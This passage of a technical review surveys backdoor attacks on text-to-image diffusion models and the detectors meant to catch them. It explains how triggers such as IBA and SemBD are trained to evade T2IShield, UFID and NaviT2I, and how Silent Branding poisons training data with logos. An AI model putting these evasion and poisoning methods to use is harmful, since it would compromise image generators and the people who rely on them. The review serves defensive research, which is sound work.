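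Rewriting also alters clean prompts. On long captions it raised the FID by 7.6 to 10.4 points, for example from 23.38 to 31.76 for the models with Rickrolling's backdoor. The increase was larger on short prompts, which Chew and colleagues attribute to harmless changes of style, since "a photo of a beautiful car" allows many pictures. In the "mb pen" test, simple paraphrasing did not raise the FID (11.19, against 12.05 with no defence), while PEPPER raised it to 37.95. The increase in FID therefore comes from PEPPER's unusual wording and added details.

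Combining T2IShield with PEPPER brought the FID on long captions back to within about a point of the undefended value for eight of the nine triggers. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates. If the system rewrites every prompt, the FID should rise as it does for PEPPER alone. If it rewrites only the prompts that T2IShield flags, it should miss most Textual Inversion triggers, which T2IShield rarely detects, yet the combination reduced that attack's success rate to 0%. Most likely, only the triggered prompts went through the language model. An operator who doesn't already know which prompts are triggered would have to accept either the higher FID or the missed triggers.

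### Lost wording and untested triggers

FID can't detect when a rewrite changes the subject, as happens in some of the published examples. "A photo of sks", where "sks" is a meaningless trigger, became a photograph of sporting rifles with ammunition boxes, presumably because SKS is also the name of a rifle. A car became a "metallic chariot", which an image model may take literally. A caption about a person lying on a bed became one about a wooden workstation by some windows, which is either a mix-up in the table or a complete failure of the rewrite. Names and lettering, which textual perturbation already puts at risk, are also easily lost when the instruction is to avoid the user's vocabulary.

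The results also depend somewhat on the rewriting model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a user can run without sending prompts to an outside company, success rates on long prompts were similar or slightly higher: 74% for "latte coffee", 9% for "beautiful car" and 24% for VillanDiffusion's "[V]". "Beautiful cat" rose to 9%, above the 2% with no defence. With 100 captions the increase could be chance, but a rewrite can also turn a tacked-on phrase into a proper part of the scene, which makes the image model more likely to draw it.

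All the tests used Stable Diffusion. Chew and colleagues leave transformer-based and other newer generators to future work, along with adaptive triggers such as backdoors built to work in long prompts. The defence also leaves the backdoor in the model, which they present as a trade-off for not needing access to the weights.

No one has yet tested PEPPER against a trigger designed to survive rewriting. The closest results concern other defences. The sentence-pattern trigger in *Trigger without Trace* still worked 35% of the time after the 2024 defence's random changes. The meaning-based trigger in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* worked on all 100 paraphrases held back from the editing, but the only detectors the attackers tested it against were T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I. Such a trigger would be hard for PEPPER to stop, because a rewrite that preserves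 what the picture should show may preserve the trigger too.

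## 2025–2026: triggers made of sentence patterns and meanings

The detectors of 2024 and 2025 look for side effects of a backdoor. T2IShield looks for words whose attention maps merge, UFID for images that hardly change when the prompt changes, and NaviT2I for a single word that affects the denoiser much more than the others do. A backdoor can work without these side effects, so an attacker who knows the detectors can try to train the model not to produce them. Two attacks from 2025 and 2026 do this, and neither uses a fixed trigger word.

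### One sentence, two triggers

*Trigger without Trace* introduced the invisible backdoor attack (IBA), whose trigger is a sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of word types such as determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. The attacker can fill the pattern with any words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, introduced SemBD, whose trigger is a meaning made up of a subject, an action, an object and a scene. The published triggers of both attacks include the same sentence about a cat and a butterfly.

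| Prompt | Pattern | Meaning | Intended to activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly" | matches | matches | IBA and SemBD |
| "Every child at the beach plays with sand" | matches | differs | IBA |
| "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" | differs | matches | SemBD |
| "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | differs | wrong subject | neither |

Like Rickrolling, IBA alters the text encoder so that a triggered prompt produces the vectors of a target sentence, such as one about the Eiffel Tower at midnight. SemBD alters only the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v, as EvilEdit does. In both cases the attacker publishes a finished model, so a developer has no poisoned pairs to sort and CEAT2I does not apply.

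### Pictures that change with the wording

If the trigger is a grammatical pattern, the random phrases that UFID adds to a prompt can break it. The backdoor then does not activate, and the images vary as they would for a clean prompt.

The first version of the backdoor also responded to sentences that only roughly fitted the pattern, and UFID flagged every triggered prompt. Zhang and colleagues then added reordered, lengthened and shortened sentences to the training data to teach the model not to respond to near matches. UFID's detection rate fell to 14.5%, while the attack success rate dropped only from 100% to 97.5%.

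Their main results, however, give UFID's detection rate for the same attack as 0.75%. The higher figure, 14.5%, is about what one would expect if UFID could not detect the attack at all, because it flagged 15.4% of prompts on an unmodified Stable Diffusion. Their headline claim that over 98% of triggered prompts escape detection on average depends on the lower figure. With 14.5%, the average falls to 94%.

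The pattern also partly survives the random changes of the 2024 textual perturbation defence, which left IBA working about a third of the time. A synonym is usually the same word type as the word it replaces, and a misspelled noun stays in the noun's position. Deleting or reordering words should work better, because that breaks the pattern. Many of the published trigger sentences are slightly odd English ("In an office works secretary"), so a filter like ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence improbable, might catch some of them, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

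### Attention maps trained to look clean

To keep the attention maps from merging, Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty on any difference between the attention responses to triggered and clean prompts. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are attention features from triggered prompts, b and b′ are features from clean prompts, E is an average, and k is a function that is large when its two inputs are similar. The discrepancy is positive if triggered prompts resemble one another more than they resemble clean ones, and zero if the two groups have the same distribution.

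Without the penalty, T2IShield's norm test caught nearly all of IBA's triggered prompts. With the penalty, the norm test caught 3.0% of them and the covariance test 0.5%. On an unmodified model, the tests flagged 9.6% and 6.3% of prompts, so they flagged IBA's triggered prompts less often than harmless ones.

During the first 60 of 600 training epochs, the attack success rate and T2IShield's detection rate rose together. After that, the detection rate fell while the backdoor kept working. Wang and colleagues, who built T2IShield, had suggested that a trigger must suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture. Merged attention maps seem instead to be the easiest way for a model to learn a backdoor, and further training seems able to undo the merging without removing the backdoor.

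### SemBD against four detectors

Chen and colleagues ran four detectors on SemBD and six earlier attacks, all on Stable Diffusion v1.5. For each attack, the table gives the success rate and the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged.

| Model | Attack success rate | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
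| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| Personalisation | 74.5% | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| Rickrolling | 97.6% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| IBA | 66.2% | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| SemBD | 100% | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

The paper does not explain the first row. It might be a false alarm rate, since a model without a backdoor has no triggered prompts to detect. A second table makes it possible to check, because it reports each detector's accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half triggered. On such a set,

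false alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

| Detector | Recall on SemBD | Accuracy | Implied false alarm rate | "No backdoor" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 52.5% | 7% | 9.8% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 39.5% | 41% | 18.7% |
| T2IShield, norm | 25.8% | 57.0% | 12% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 2.0% | 48.5% | 5% | 5.4% |

The implied rates are within three percentage points of the unexplained row for every detector except UFID, so the row is very probably a false alarm rate. The implied rates are still approximate, because the two tables must come from separate test runs. For Rickrolling, NaviT2I's accuracy is 88.3%, which is higher than its recall of 68.6% would allow even with no false alarms.

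NaviT2I and the covariance test are therefore close to chance on SemBD. UFID is also close to chance if its false alarm rate is 18.7%. If the rate is 41%, UFID flags clean prompts twice as often as triggered ones. The higher rate is plausible, because Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of about 50% when they re-tested UFID.

Only the norm test detects a real signal, though a weak one. It flags triggered prompts at roughly twice the rate of clean ones. When Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with six random seeds, the test's detection rate ranged from 12.0%, which equals its false alarm rate, to 36.4%. If 10 prompts in 10,000 contained the trigger, the test would flag two or three of them along with nearly 1,200 clean prompts.

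Chen and colleagues write that IBA remains highly detectable by NaviT2I, which flagged 83.0% of its triggered prompts. But NaviT2I's accuracy on IBA was 49.5%, so by the same calculation it must have flagged about 84% of the clean prompts too. It could not distinguish the two groups, probably because this copy of IBA had damaged the model so badly that ordinary prompts looked abnormal.

Zhai and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks on NaviT2I were ineffective after testing a one-token trigger with a penalty on its signal. They did not test a trigger spread over a whole sentence. Such a trigger has no single influential word, so removing any one token need not have an unusually large effect.

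### How much of the evasion comes from the target

SemBD differs from earlier attacks in both its trigger and its target, which is a scene with several objects, such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars. To separate the trigger's effect from the target's, Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with a single object as the target.

| Detector | Several objects: flagged | Several objects: accuracy | One object: flagged | One object: accuracy |
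|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 60.2% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 35.5% |
| T2IShield, norm | 25.8% | 57.0% | 100% | 80.4% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 2.0% | 48.5% | 98.0% | 88.0% |

With a single-object target, T2IShield catches nearly every triggered prompt, even though the trigger is still a meaning. False alarms rise to about 39% for the norm test and 22% for the covariance test, but both tests become much more accurate. SemBD's success against T2IShield therefore comes mostly from the choice of target.

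The probable mechanism is that the edit makes the keys and values at each position of a triggered prompt resemble those at the same position of the target prompt. If the target names an astronaut, a horse and a backpack, different positions attend to different parts of the picture, as they do for an ordinary prompt, but if it names one object, most positions attend to that object and their attention maps merge.

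The trigger matters more for NaviT2I, which detected only a third of the triggered prompts even with the simpler target. UFID did no better than before, so neither target helps it.

IBA may also benefit from its targets, which are short sentences about several things, such as a motorcycle in a field with a tree. The covariance test flagged 93.5% of IBA's triggered prompts in the single-object test, with an accuracy of 83.0%, although IBA's training penalises unusual attention maps. But in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, the penalty alone reduced the norm test's detection from nearly 100% to almost nothing, with the targets unchanged. The penalty and the multi-object targets therefore seem to be two separate ways to keep attention maps normal, and T2IShield was calibrated on two attacks that used neither.

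### What the attacker gives up

IBA can damage ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues report a small loss on clean prompts, with an FID of 20.82 against 19.08 for the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues measured a much larger loss, with an FID of 48.70 against 20.59. In their test, the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt also fell from 26.44 to 15.85, and the attack success rate was only 66.2%. For comparison, the clean model's pictures had a CLIP similarity of 9.63 to the attacker's target, an unrelated text.

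Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and may have trained IBA badly. But IBA's own inventors found it sensitive to training settings. Too much weight on the backdoor raised the FID to about 51, and too many triggered examples raised it to 59.8. Longer sentence patterns also tended to raise the FID, perhaps because the model starts to associate unrelated words with the target.

On clean prompts, SemBD had an FID of 23.83 and a CLIP similarity of 25.32, about the same as other attacks in the comparison. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and is 0 if they are identical. When pictures from the clean and backdoored models were compared for the same prompt, SemBD scored 0.33 and EvilEdit 0.19. SemBD therefore changes pictures for clean prompts more than EvilEdit does, but without making them less realistic. On the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, the backdoor worked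 in 99.8% of cases with almost no change in FID, but the paper gives no detection rates for that model.

Accidental activation is a more basic problem for a trigger made of meaning. In an early version of SemBD, fragments of the trigger scene such as "a butterfly" or "the cat ran" produced the target. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the edited matrices to match the original model on incomplete versions of the scene, which suppressed the unwanted activations in their examples.

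This correction also happens to remove signals that two defences need. T2IShield's halving search works only if one half of the prompt produces the target, and with SemBD neither half should. GrainPS tests pairs of words, and the corrected matrices do not affect short phrases. GrainPS would probably find little on SemBD, though nobody has published a test.

The boundary between trigger and non-trigger is still hard to draw. The paper supports SemBD's generalisation across paraphrases with a proof. Suppose the text vectors of two prompts, T(y) and T(y′), differ by at most ε. The outputs A of the cross-attention layer then differ by at most

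‖A(y) − A(y′)‖ ≤ ε · (C₁‖W_v‖ + C₂‖W_k‖‖W_v‖)

where C₁ is the square root of the number of image regions, and C₂ depends on the size of the queries and text vectors. Similar text vectors thus lead to similar pictures, at least if ε is small enough for the bound to mean anything.

However, the proof relies only on paraphrases having similar vectors, so it applies equally to any other pair of prompts with similar vectors. Among eleven paraphrases of the cat sentence, the cosine similarity of the CLIP vectors ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" changes little more than the animal in the basic sentence and is probably closer to it than the most distant paraphrase is. If so, no single cut-off distance would include every paraphrase and exclude the dog sentence. If the proof implies that paraphrases activate the backdoor, it also implies that some prompts with different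 meanings will activate it by accident.

A narrower trigger is less likely to be set off by accident, but it also affects fewer people. The 100% success rate was measured on 100 GPT-4 descriptions of essentially one scene, and a user who never asks for that scene never sees the target. Other versions of the attack used similarly specific triggers, such as a man holding an umbrella in the street. IBA has the same limitation by design, because Zhang and colleagues chose the sentence pattern that was rarest in a large collection of real users' prompts. EvilEdit's trigger, however, is "beautiful cat", a phrase many people would type on their own. IBA and SemBD are therefore better suited to an attacker who can choose the prompt than to one who waits for strangers to write it.

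Both backdoors largely survive further training. SemBD still worked more than 90% of the time after continued training on captioned Pokémon pictures. Zhang and colleagues retrained the text encoder of several backdoored models on clean captions, and after 500 steps IBA still worked 85.5% of the time. EvilEdit's success rate fell from 75.8% to 12.3% in the same test, although it had survived 1,500 steps in the EvilEdit paper's own experiments. Retraining the encoder changes the vectors that EvilEdit's altered matrices were computed for, which may explain the difference.

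### Rewriting the prompt

Chen and colleagues did not test SemBD against the 2024 method of random changes or against PEPPER. They describe UFID as a defence that uses textual perturbation, which may give the impression that they tested SemBD against altered prompts. UFID alters copies of the prompt only to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The closest evidence is the 100 paraphrases, all of which activated the backdoor. Even a version with emojis for the cat and the butterfly triggered it. A defence that only rephrases the user's request would therefore fail.

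PEPPER's sensory synonyms change a prompt more than rephrasing does. If PEPPER turned the cat into "a small striped animal", the trigger might lack its subject, and SemBD's training pushes the model to behave normally when an element is missing. Random letter edits could have the same effect by changing "cat" to "car", though as usual they would also damage the picture. Running the 100 paraphrases through both defences would show whether they stop the trigger. The test could also measure how often the image still shows what the user asked for, since a defence could succeed simply by removing the requested scene.

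Defenders have been slow to address these triggers. In September 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* evaluated its detector on BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and two newer attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA, but not on IBA or SemBD.

### Poisoned pairs with honest captions

Triggers without a fixed word have also appeared in training data. Most poisoned pairs are easy to recognise because the picture does not fit the caption. For example, a program that scores how well pictures and captions agree could filter out a caption about a dragon paired with a picture of Hello Kitty.

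The attack in *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) removes this signal. Each poisoned picture still shows what its caption describes but carries nearly invisible noise. The trigger combines synonyms with a change in sentence structure. The paper reports that the attack has a high success rate, does little harm to ordinary pictures and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

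Such a trigger could also be a problem for CEAT2I. The method might still sort the pairs correctly, but if the synonyms vary from caption to caption, it may find no recurring token to erase.

### Silent Branding: a logo without a trigger

Unlike these attacks, *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) needs nothing in the prompt to activate it. In its scenario, a company that wants to spread its logo takes a set of attractive pictures and blends the logo into them where it looks natural, such as on a backpack. It leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the set for others to train on. Models trained on these pictures draw the logo in response to ordinary prompts. Strictly speaking, this is data poisoning and not a backdoor, because no trigger separates normal behaviour from the attacker's.

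The attack exploits a known weakness of fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When prompted for "a cozy campfire scene", the model included the toy. Because the captions didn't indicate when the toy should appear, the model learned to draw it even when the prompt didn't mention it.

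The main experiment used 3,000 pictures generated by Midjourney and a set of 78 tarot cards, with eight invented logos. A program looked for the logo in 100 pictures generated from new prompts. For comparison, other versions used a trigger, either the common phrase "4K, high quality" or the word "backpack". The table shows how often the logo appeared after training on the Midjourney pictures.

| Share of pictures with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
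|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, the logo had to be in every training picture to have about the same effect as putting it in 5% of them with a trigger. A company that publishes its own dataset can do this, but someone who slips pictures into a large collection controlled by others usually cannot. The results on the tarot cards were similar, with the logo appearing 39.7% of the time when it was on every training card. The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer model with a transformer as its denoiser, although the logo appeared less often (23.9% after training on the Midjourney pictures).

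Altering the prompt cannot help, because no part of the prompt causes the logo. Misspelling, translating or fully rewriting it doesn't change the model, which has learned to add logos to things. Concept editing has no trigger word to disable either. The detectors fail because they look for prompts that behave differently from clean ones, and on this model clean prompts produce the logo too. If UFID or NaviT2I sets its threshold using the suspect model's clean prompts, that threshold already includes the backdoor's effect.

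Filtering the training pairs one at a time is also ineffective. Real backpacks have logos, so a single picture of a backpack with a logo is not suspicious. The logo changed the CLIP similarity between pictures and captions by only 0.008 on average, so a filter that discards poorly matching pairs would keep nearly all of them. In a test with 25 altered and 25 original pictures, people rarely identified the altered ones, and GPT-4o rejected altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals.

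No one has tested this, but CEAT2I might do somewhat better when only some pictures carry the logo, because repeated training on the same shape could change the model faster than training on varied pictures. The developer could then discard the flagged pairs, though the search for a trigger would find nothing. If every picture has the logo, there are no clean pairs for comparison.

The logo is detectable because it recurs, so a defender has to look at many pictures together. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could spot the repeated pattern when given several training pictures at once and asked about the whole set. Once it had found the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in the following ones. Long inputs with many pictures need a lot of computation, so the researchers left a more efficient version for future work. The same check should work on a finished model if the user generates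 pictures from unrelated prompts and looks for anything that recurs. With a quarter of the Midjourney pictures altered, about five in fifty generated pictures would contain the logo.

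## 2026: detectors built on how clean generation behaves

IBA and SemBD evade detectors that look for a particular side effect. Three detectors from 2026 instead measure how a model normally generates pictures from clean prompts and flag any prompt that makes it depart from that pattern. *Backdoor Sentinel* (February) monitors how much the predicted noise changes from one denoising step to the next. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April) introduced SET, which strengthens and weakens the model's attention and measures the response. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September) introduced Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which forecasts each step of a clean generation.

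| Detector | Image models tested | IBA or SemBD tested | Informed attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Sentinel | Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5, XL and v3 Medium (a transformer) | neither | yes |
| SET | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | IBA only | no |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and XL; v3.5 and PixArt-α (transformers) | neither | no |

### Noise predictions that jump

Backdoor Sentinel compares the denoiser's noise predictions at neighbouring steps:

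TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_(t−1))

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency and MSE for mean squared error. For clean prompts, this value stays within a narrow range at each step. In four backdoored models, triggered prompts made it jump at certain steps. The paper attributes these jumps to the trigger disrupting the usual generation process.

The test needs only a log of the noise predictions, so an auditor who cannot see the weights can run it. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to compute the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step, and flags a prompt if its value exceeds the following threshold at any checked step:

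τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

The factor k_t ranges from 2.5, where clean values vary most, to 6, where they vary least. The program checks about the first 30 of 50 steps, so a low factor throughout would cause many false alarms. If the values were independent and Gaussian, a factor of 2.5 at every step would flag about one clean prompt in six.

These are the results on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Attack | NaviT2I, AUROC | Backdoor Sentinel, AUROC | Backdoor Sentinel, accuracy |
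|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 95.4% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 85.8% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| EvilEdit | 74.8% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 65.8% | 81.3% | 74.9% |

The DreamBooth backdoor disturbs the noise mostly in middle or later steps, so NaviT2I, which measures only the first step, misses it. On Stable Diffusion XL, Backdoor Sentinel had an average AUROC of 82.5% over four attacks, but only 65.3% on EvilEdit. Stable Diffusion v3 Medium predicts a velocity instead of the noise, so there Backdoor Sentinel compares successive states of the unfinished picture. The only attack tested on this model was BadT2I, where Backdoor Sentinel's AUROCs were 83.0% and 92.1% for the two triggers and NaviT2I was at chance.

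### Repairing the model at the affected steps

Further training on clean pictures with triggered captions removes a backdoor quickly, as Zhai and colleagues found, but the defender normally has to know the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* avoids this by keeping the whole flagged prompt:

1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of one flagged prompt. It adds scenery before or after but keeps the original wording, so every version contains the trigger.
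2. A separate image model draws a clean picture for each version, and the suspect model draws its own. The separate model need not be free of backdoors in general, as long as it draws this prompt correctly.
3. The model's owner fine-tunes the suspect model for 50 training steps, only at noise levels in the range where the detector found anomalies. This takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

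The training loss is

L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

where c is the triggered prompt, and x_ref,t and x_poison,t are the clean picture and the suspect model's picture with noise added. The first term is the ordinary training formula, now with the right picture for the triggered prompt. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the route to the target. With the first term alone, the average attack success rate after 50 steps was still 39.2%.

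| Backdoor | No repair | UCE | ReFACT | Backdoor Sentinel | FID on clean prompts, before → after Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 0.6% | 37.3% | 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 92.9% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

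The average FID on clean prompts changed little, from 42.9 to 42.4, because the DreamBooth model, which the attack had badly damaged, improved by about 20 points while the other three got worse by 4 to 8. UCE did more harm, raising the FID above 110 for EvilEdit and for BadT2I's invisible character. In a model repaired against the invisible character, prompts with five copies of it activated the backdoor only about 0.1% of the time.

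The repair may not work on IBA, which trains its backdoor not to respond to lengthened versions of its sentence pattern. The 100 longer prompts might therefore not activate the backdoor, and the fine-tuning would then correct outputs that were already normal. SemBD's trigger is a meaning, which added scenery should leave intact.

### Attackers who know about the noise test

*Backdoor Sentinel* includes three tests of evasion. In one, the attacker adds a penalty to the backdoor's training loss:

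L_attack = L_backdoor + α Σ_t ‖ε̂_t − ε̂_(t−1)‖²

As α rose, detection got worse, but so did the images from both clean and triggered prompts. The penalty is a crude way to hide a backdoor because it favours noise predictions that do not change at all, whereas in clean generation they change by a normal amount at each step. IBA's penalty on attention maps made triggered prompts resemble clean ones, and the backdoor kept working. A similar attack here would match the TNC values of triggered prompts to those of clean prompts.

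In another test, the researchers planted BadT2I only at the low noise levels that the detector does not check. The backdoor never worked, because the low-noise steps come last and only refine detail. When they planted it only at the higher noise levels, it worked every time, and the detector classified 93% to 94% of prompts correctly.

Users can normally adjust the guidance strength s. Detection got much worse when the clean baseline came from a different strength than the one in use, and recovered when the two matched. An operator would therefore need a separate baseline for each strength on offer.

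### SET: scaling the attention

SET multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor λ before softmax turns them into weights:

R^λ = softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) V

At λ = 1, R^λ is the ordinary output. A larger λ concentrates each region's attention on its highest-scoring word, and a smaller one spreads it more evenly. SET records the mean squared difference between R^λ and the ordinary output.

Li and colleagues show why a trigger could affect this response with one image region and two words. If the words have scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, then close to λ = 1 the output changes at the rate

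p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Scores | Weights | v₁ − v₂ | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Trigger takes nearly all the attention | 6 and 0 | 0.998 and 0.002 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Trigger has an unusual value | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 3 | 0.59 |

A trigger can thus make the response weaker or stronger than normal, so a detector has to look for differences in both directions.

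SET uses five factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) in the first five denoising steps. It also scales self-attention, the layers that connect image regions with one another. A small network g then maps each prompt's list of responses f(x) to a point, and training on 1,000 clean prompts gathers these points inside a ball with centre c and radius R by minimising

R² + (1/νN) Σᵢ max(0, ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − c‖² − R²)

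Here N is the number of clean prompts, and ν controls how many of their points may fall outside the ball. SET flags any prompt whose point lies outside it.

The accompanying theorem adds little support. It proves that the average response of each group of prompts grows as Γ(λ − 1)² near λ = 1, so clean and triggered averages differ there if their coefficients Γ differ. But the theorem assumes that the coefficients differ, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies to averages, not to single prompts, and only near λ = 1, while SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20.

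Li and colleagues tested SET on 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts per attack:

| Attack | T2IShield, covariance, AUROC | NaviT2I, AUROC | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 70.8% | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 5.5% | 54.9% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

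On IBA, SET ranks prompts well but sets its decision threshold in the wrong place. Its 64.9% accuracy on a balanced test means its recall was only 30 percentage points above its false alarm rate. T2IShield's AUROC of 5.5% means its covariance test ranked IBA's triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones almost every time, so reversing its verdict would have given an AUROC of 94.5%. IBA's training evidently overshot, and a test that flagged unusually normal prompts as well as abnormal ones might have caught it.

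SET's results depend heavily on its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Measuring three steps instead of five lowered it to 42.0%, and measuring seven lowered it to 68.3%. The drop after adding 200 clean prompts suggests that the signal is unstable. A defender without triggered prompts could not tell which settings work, so 95.1% probably overstates the AUROC they would get in practice.

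### NDDL: forecasting the next step

NDDL summarises each denoising step in a short list of numbers and forecasts how the list will change. The numbers come from the first cross-attention layer, the compressed picture and the predicted noise.

| Source | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | entropy (how widely attention spreads over the words); effective rank (how many distinct patterns the map contains); token importance (each token's average share of attention); head diversity (how much the layer's parallel attention calculations differ) |
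| Compressed picture | size of the values; size of the latest change; curvature (how sharply the direction of change turns); energy in coarse, medium and fine detail |
| Predicted noise | size of the values; their variance; size of the latest change; energy in coarse, medium and fine detail |

One descriptor, the effective rank, is exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where the p_k are the attention matrix's singular values, scaled to sum to one. If all words have attention maps of the same shape, as in T2IShield's assimilation phenomenon, the effective rank is 1. For a model with eight attention heads, 77 token positions and four image channels, the descriptors form a list r_t of 142 numbers at each step. NDDL rescales these numbers using clean data so that no group of descriptors dominates.

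A network G, trained only on clean prompts, takes the list and the step number and forecasts the change. The forecast for the next step is r̂_(t+1) = r_t + G(r_t, t), and the error is

E_t = (1/d) ‖r_(t+1) − r̂_(t+1)‖²

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's anomaly score S. It flags the prompt if S exceeds μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores for a separate set of clean prompts, and m is a weight.

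Suppose the error is normally about 1.0, and a trigger raises it to 3.0 for five of fifteen steps. The average over all fifteen is 1.67, but the window covering those five steps averages 3.0. If clean scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and m is 2, the threshold is 1.8, so only the windowed score would flag the prompt. If clean scores followed a Gaussian, m = 2 would flag 2.3% of clean prompts and m = 3 only 0.13%. The real rates are probably higher, because the highest of several averages tends to have a long upper tail.

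To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, NDDL replaces one token at a time with low-meaning words such as "the", "of" and "with". It first discards any of these words that noticeably change the scores of clean prompts. For the token at position i it then computes

Cᵢ = S(p) − median_v S(p with token i replaced by v)

A large Cᵢ means that the prompt looks much more normal without the token. Taking the median over several substitutes keeps one poor replacement from skewing the result. NDDL identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, 98.5% with "cool car" and 89.2% with the sentence "I like this photo." On SemBD, the method would probably flag ordinary words such as "cat" and "butterfly", because replacing either breaks the trigger scene.

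### NDDL's results

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL correctly classified between 96.8% and 99.0% of prompts for each of five attacks: BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling, MasqLoRA and STEBA. MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a style or subject, and STEBA is a faster way of planting a backdoor. Accuracy on Stable Diffusion XL was similar. Against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion v3.5, a transformer, NDDL was 91.2% accurate and NaviT2I was 83.8% accurate. On PixArt-α, also a transformer, their accuracies were 92.3% and 85.5%.

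The EvilEdit results look less impressive beside those from other papers. The table shows the AUROC of the same older detectors in four sets of experiments.

| Detector | Zhai and colleagues | SET's tests | Backdoor Sentinel's tests | NDDL's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 44.5% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 62.2% |
| T2IShield (norm test, where specified) | 54.6% | 36.3% | 53.6% | 85.8% |
| NaviT2I | 84.5% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 95.5% |
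| The paper's own new detector | – | 83.4% | 80.4% | 98.6% |

Every older detector did much better in NDDL's experiments than elsewhere, so those experiments probably tested an easier version of the problem. In the SET and Backdoor Sentinel tests, nearly all the triggered EvilEdit prompts mention a cat or a dog and few or none of the clean ones do, so a detector that reacted only to the animal would score well. Clean prompts about ordinary cats and dogs would have made a better comparison.

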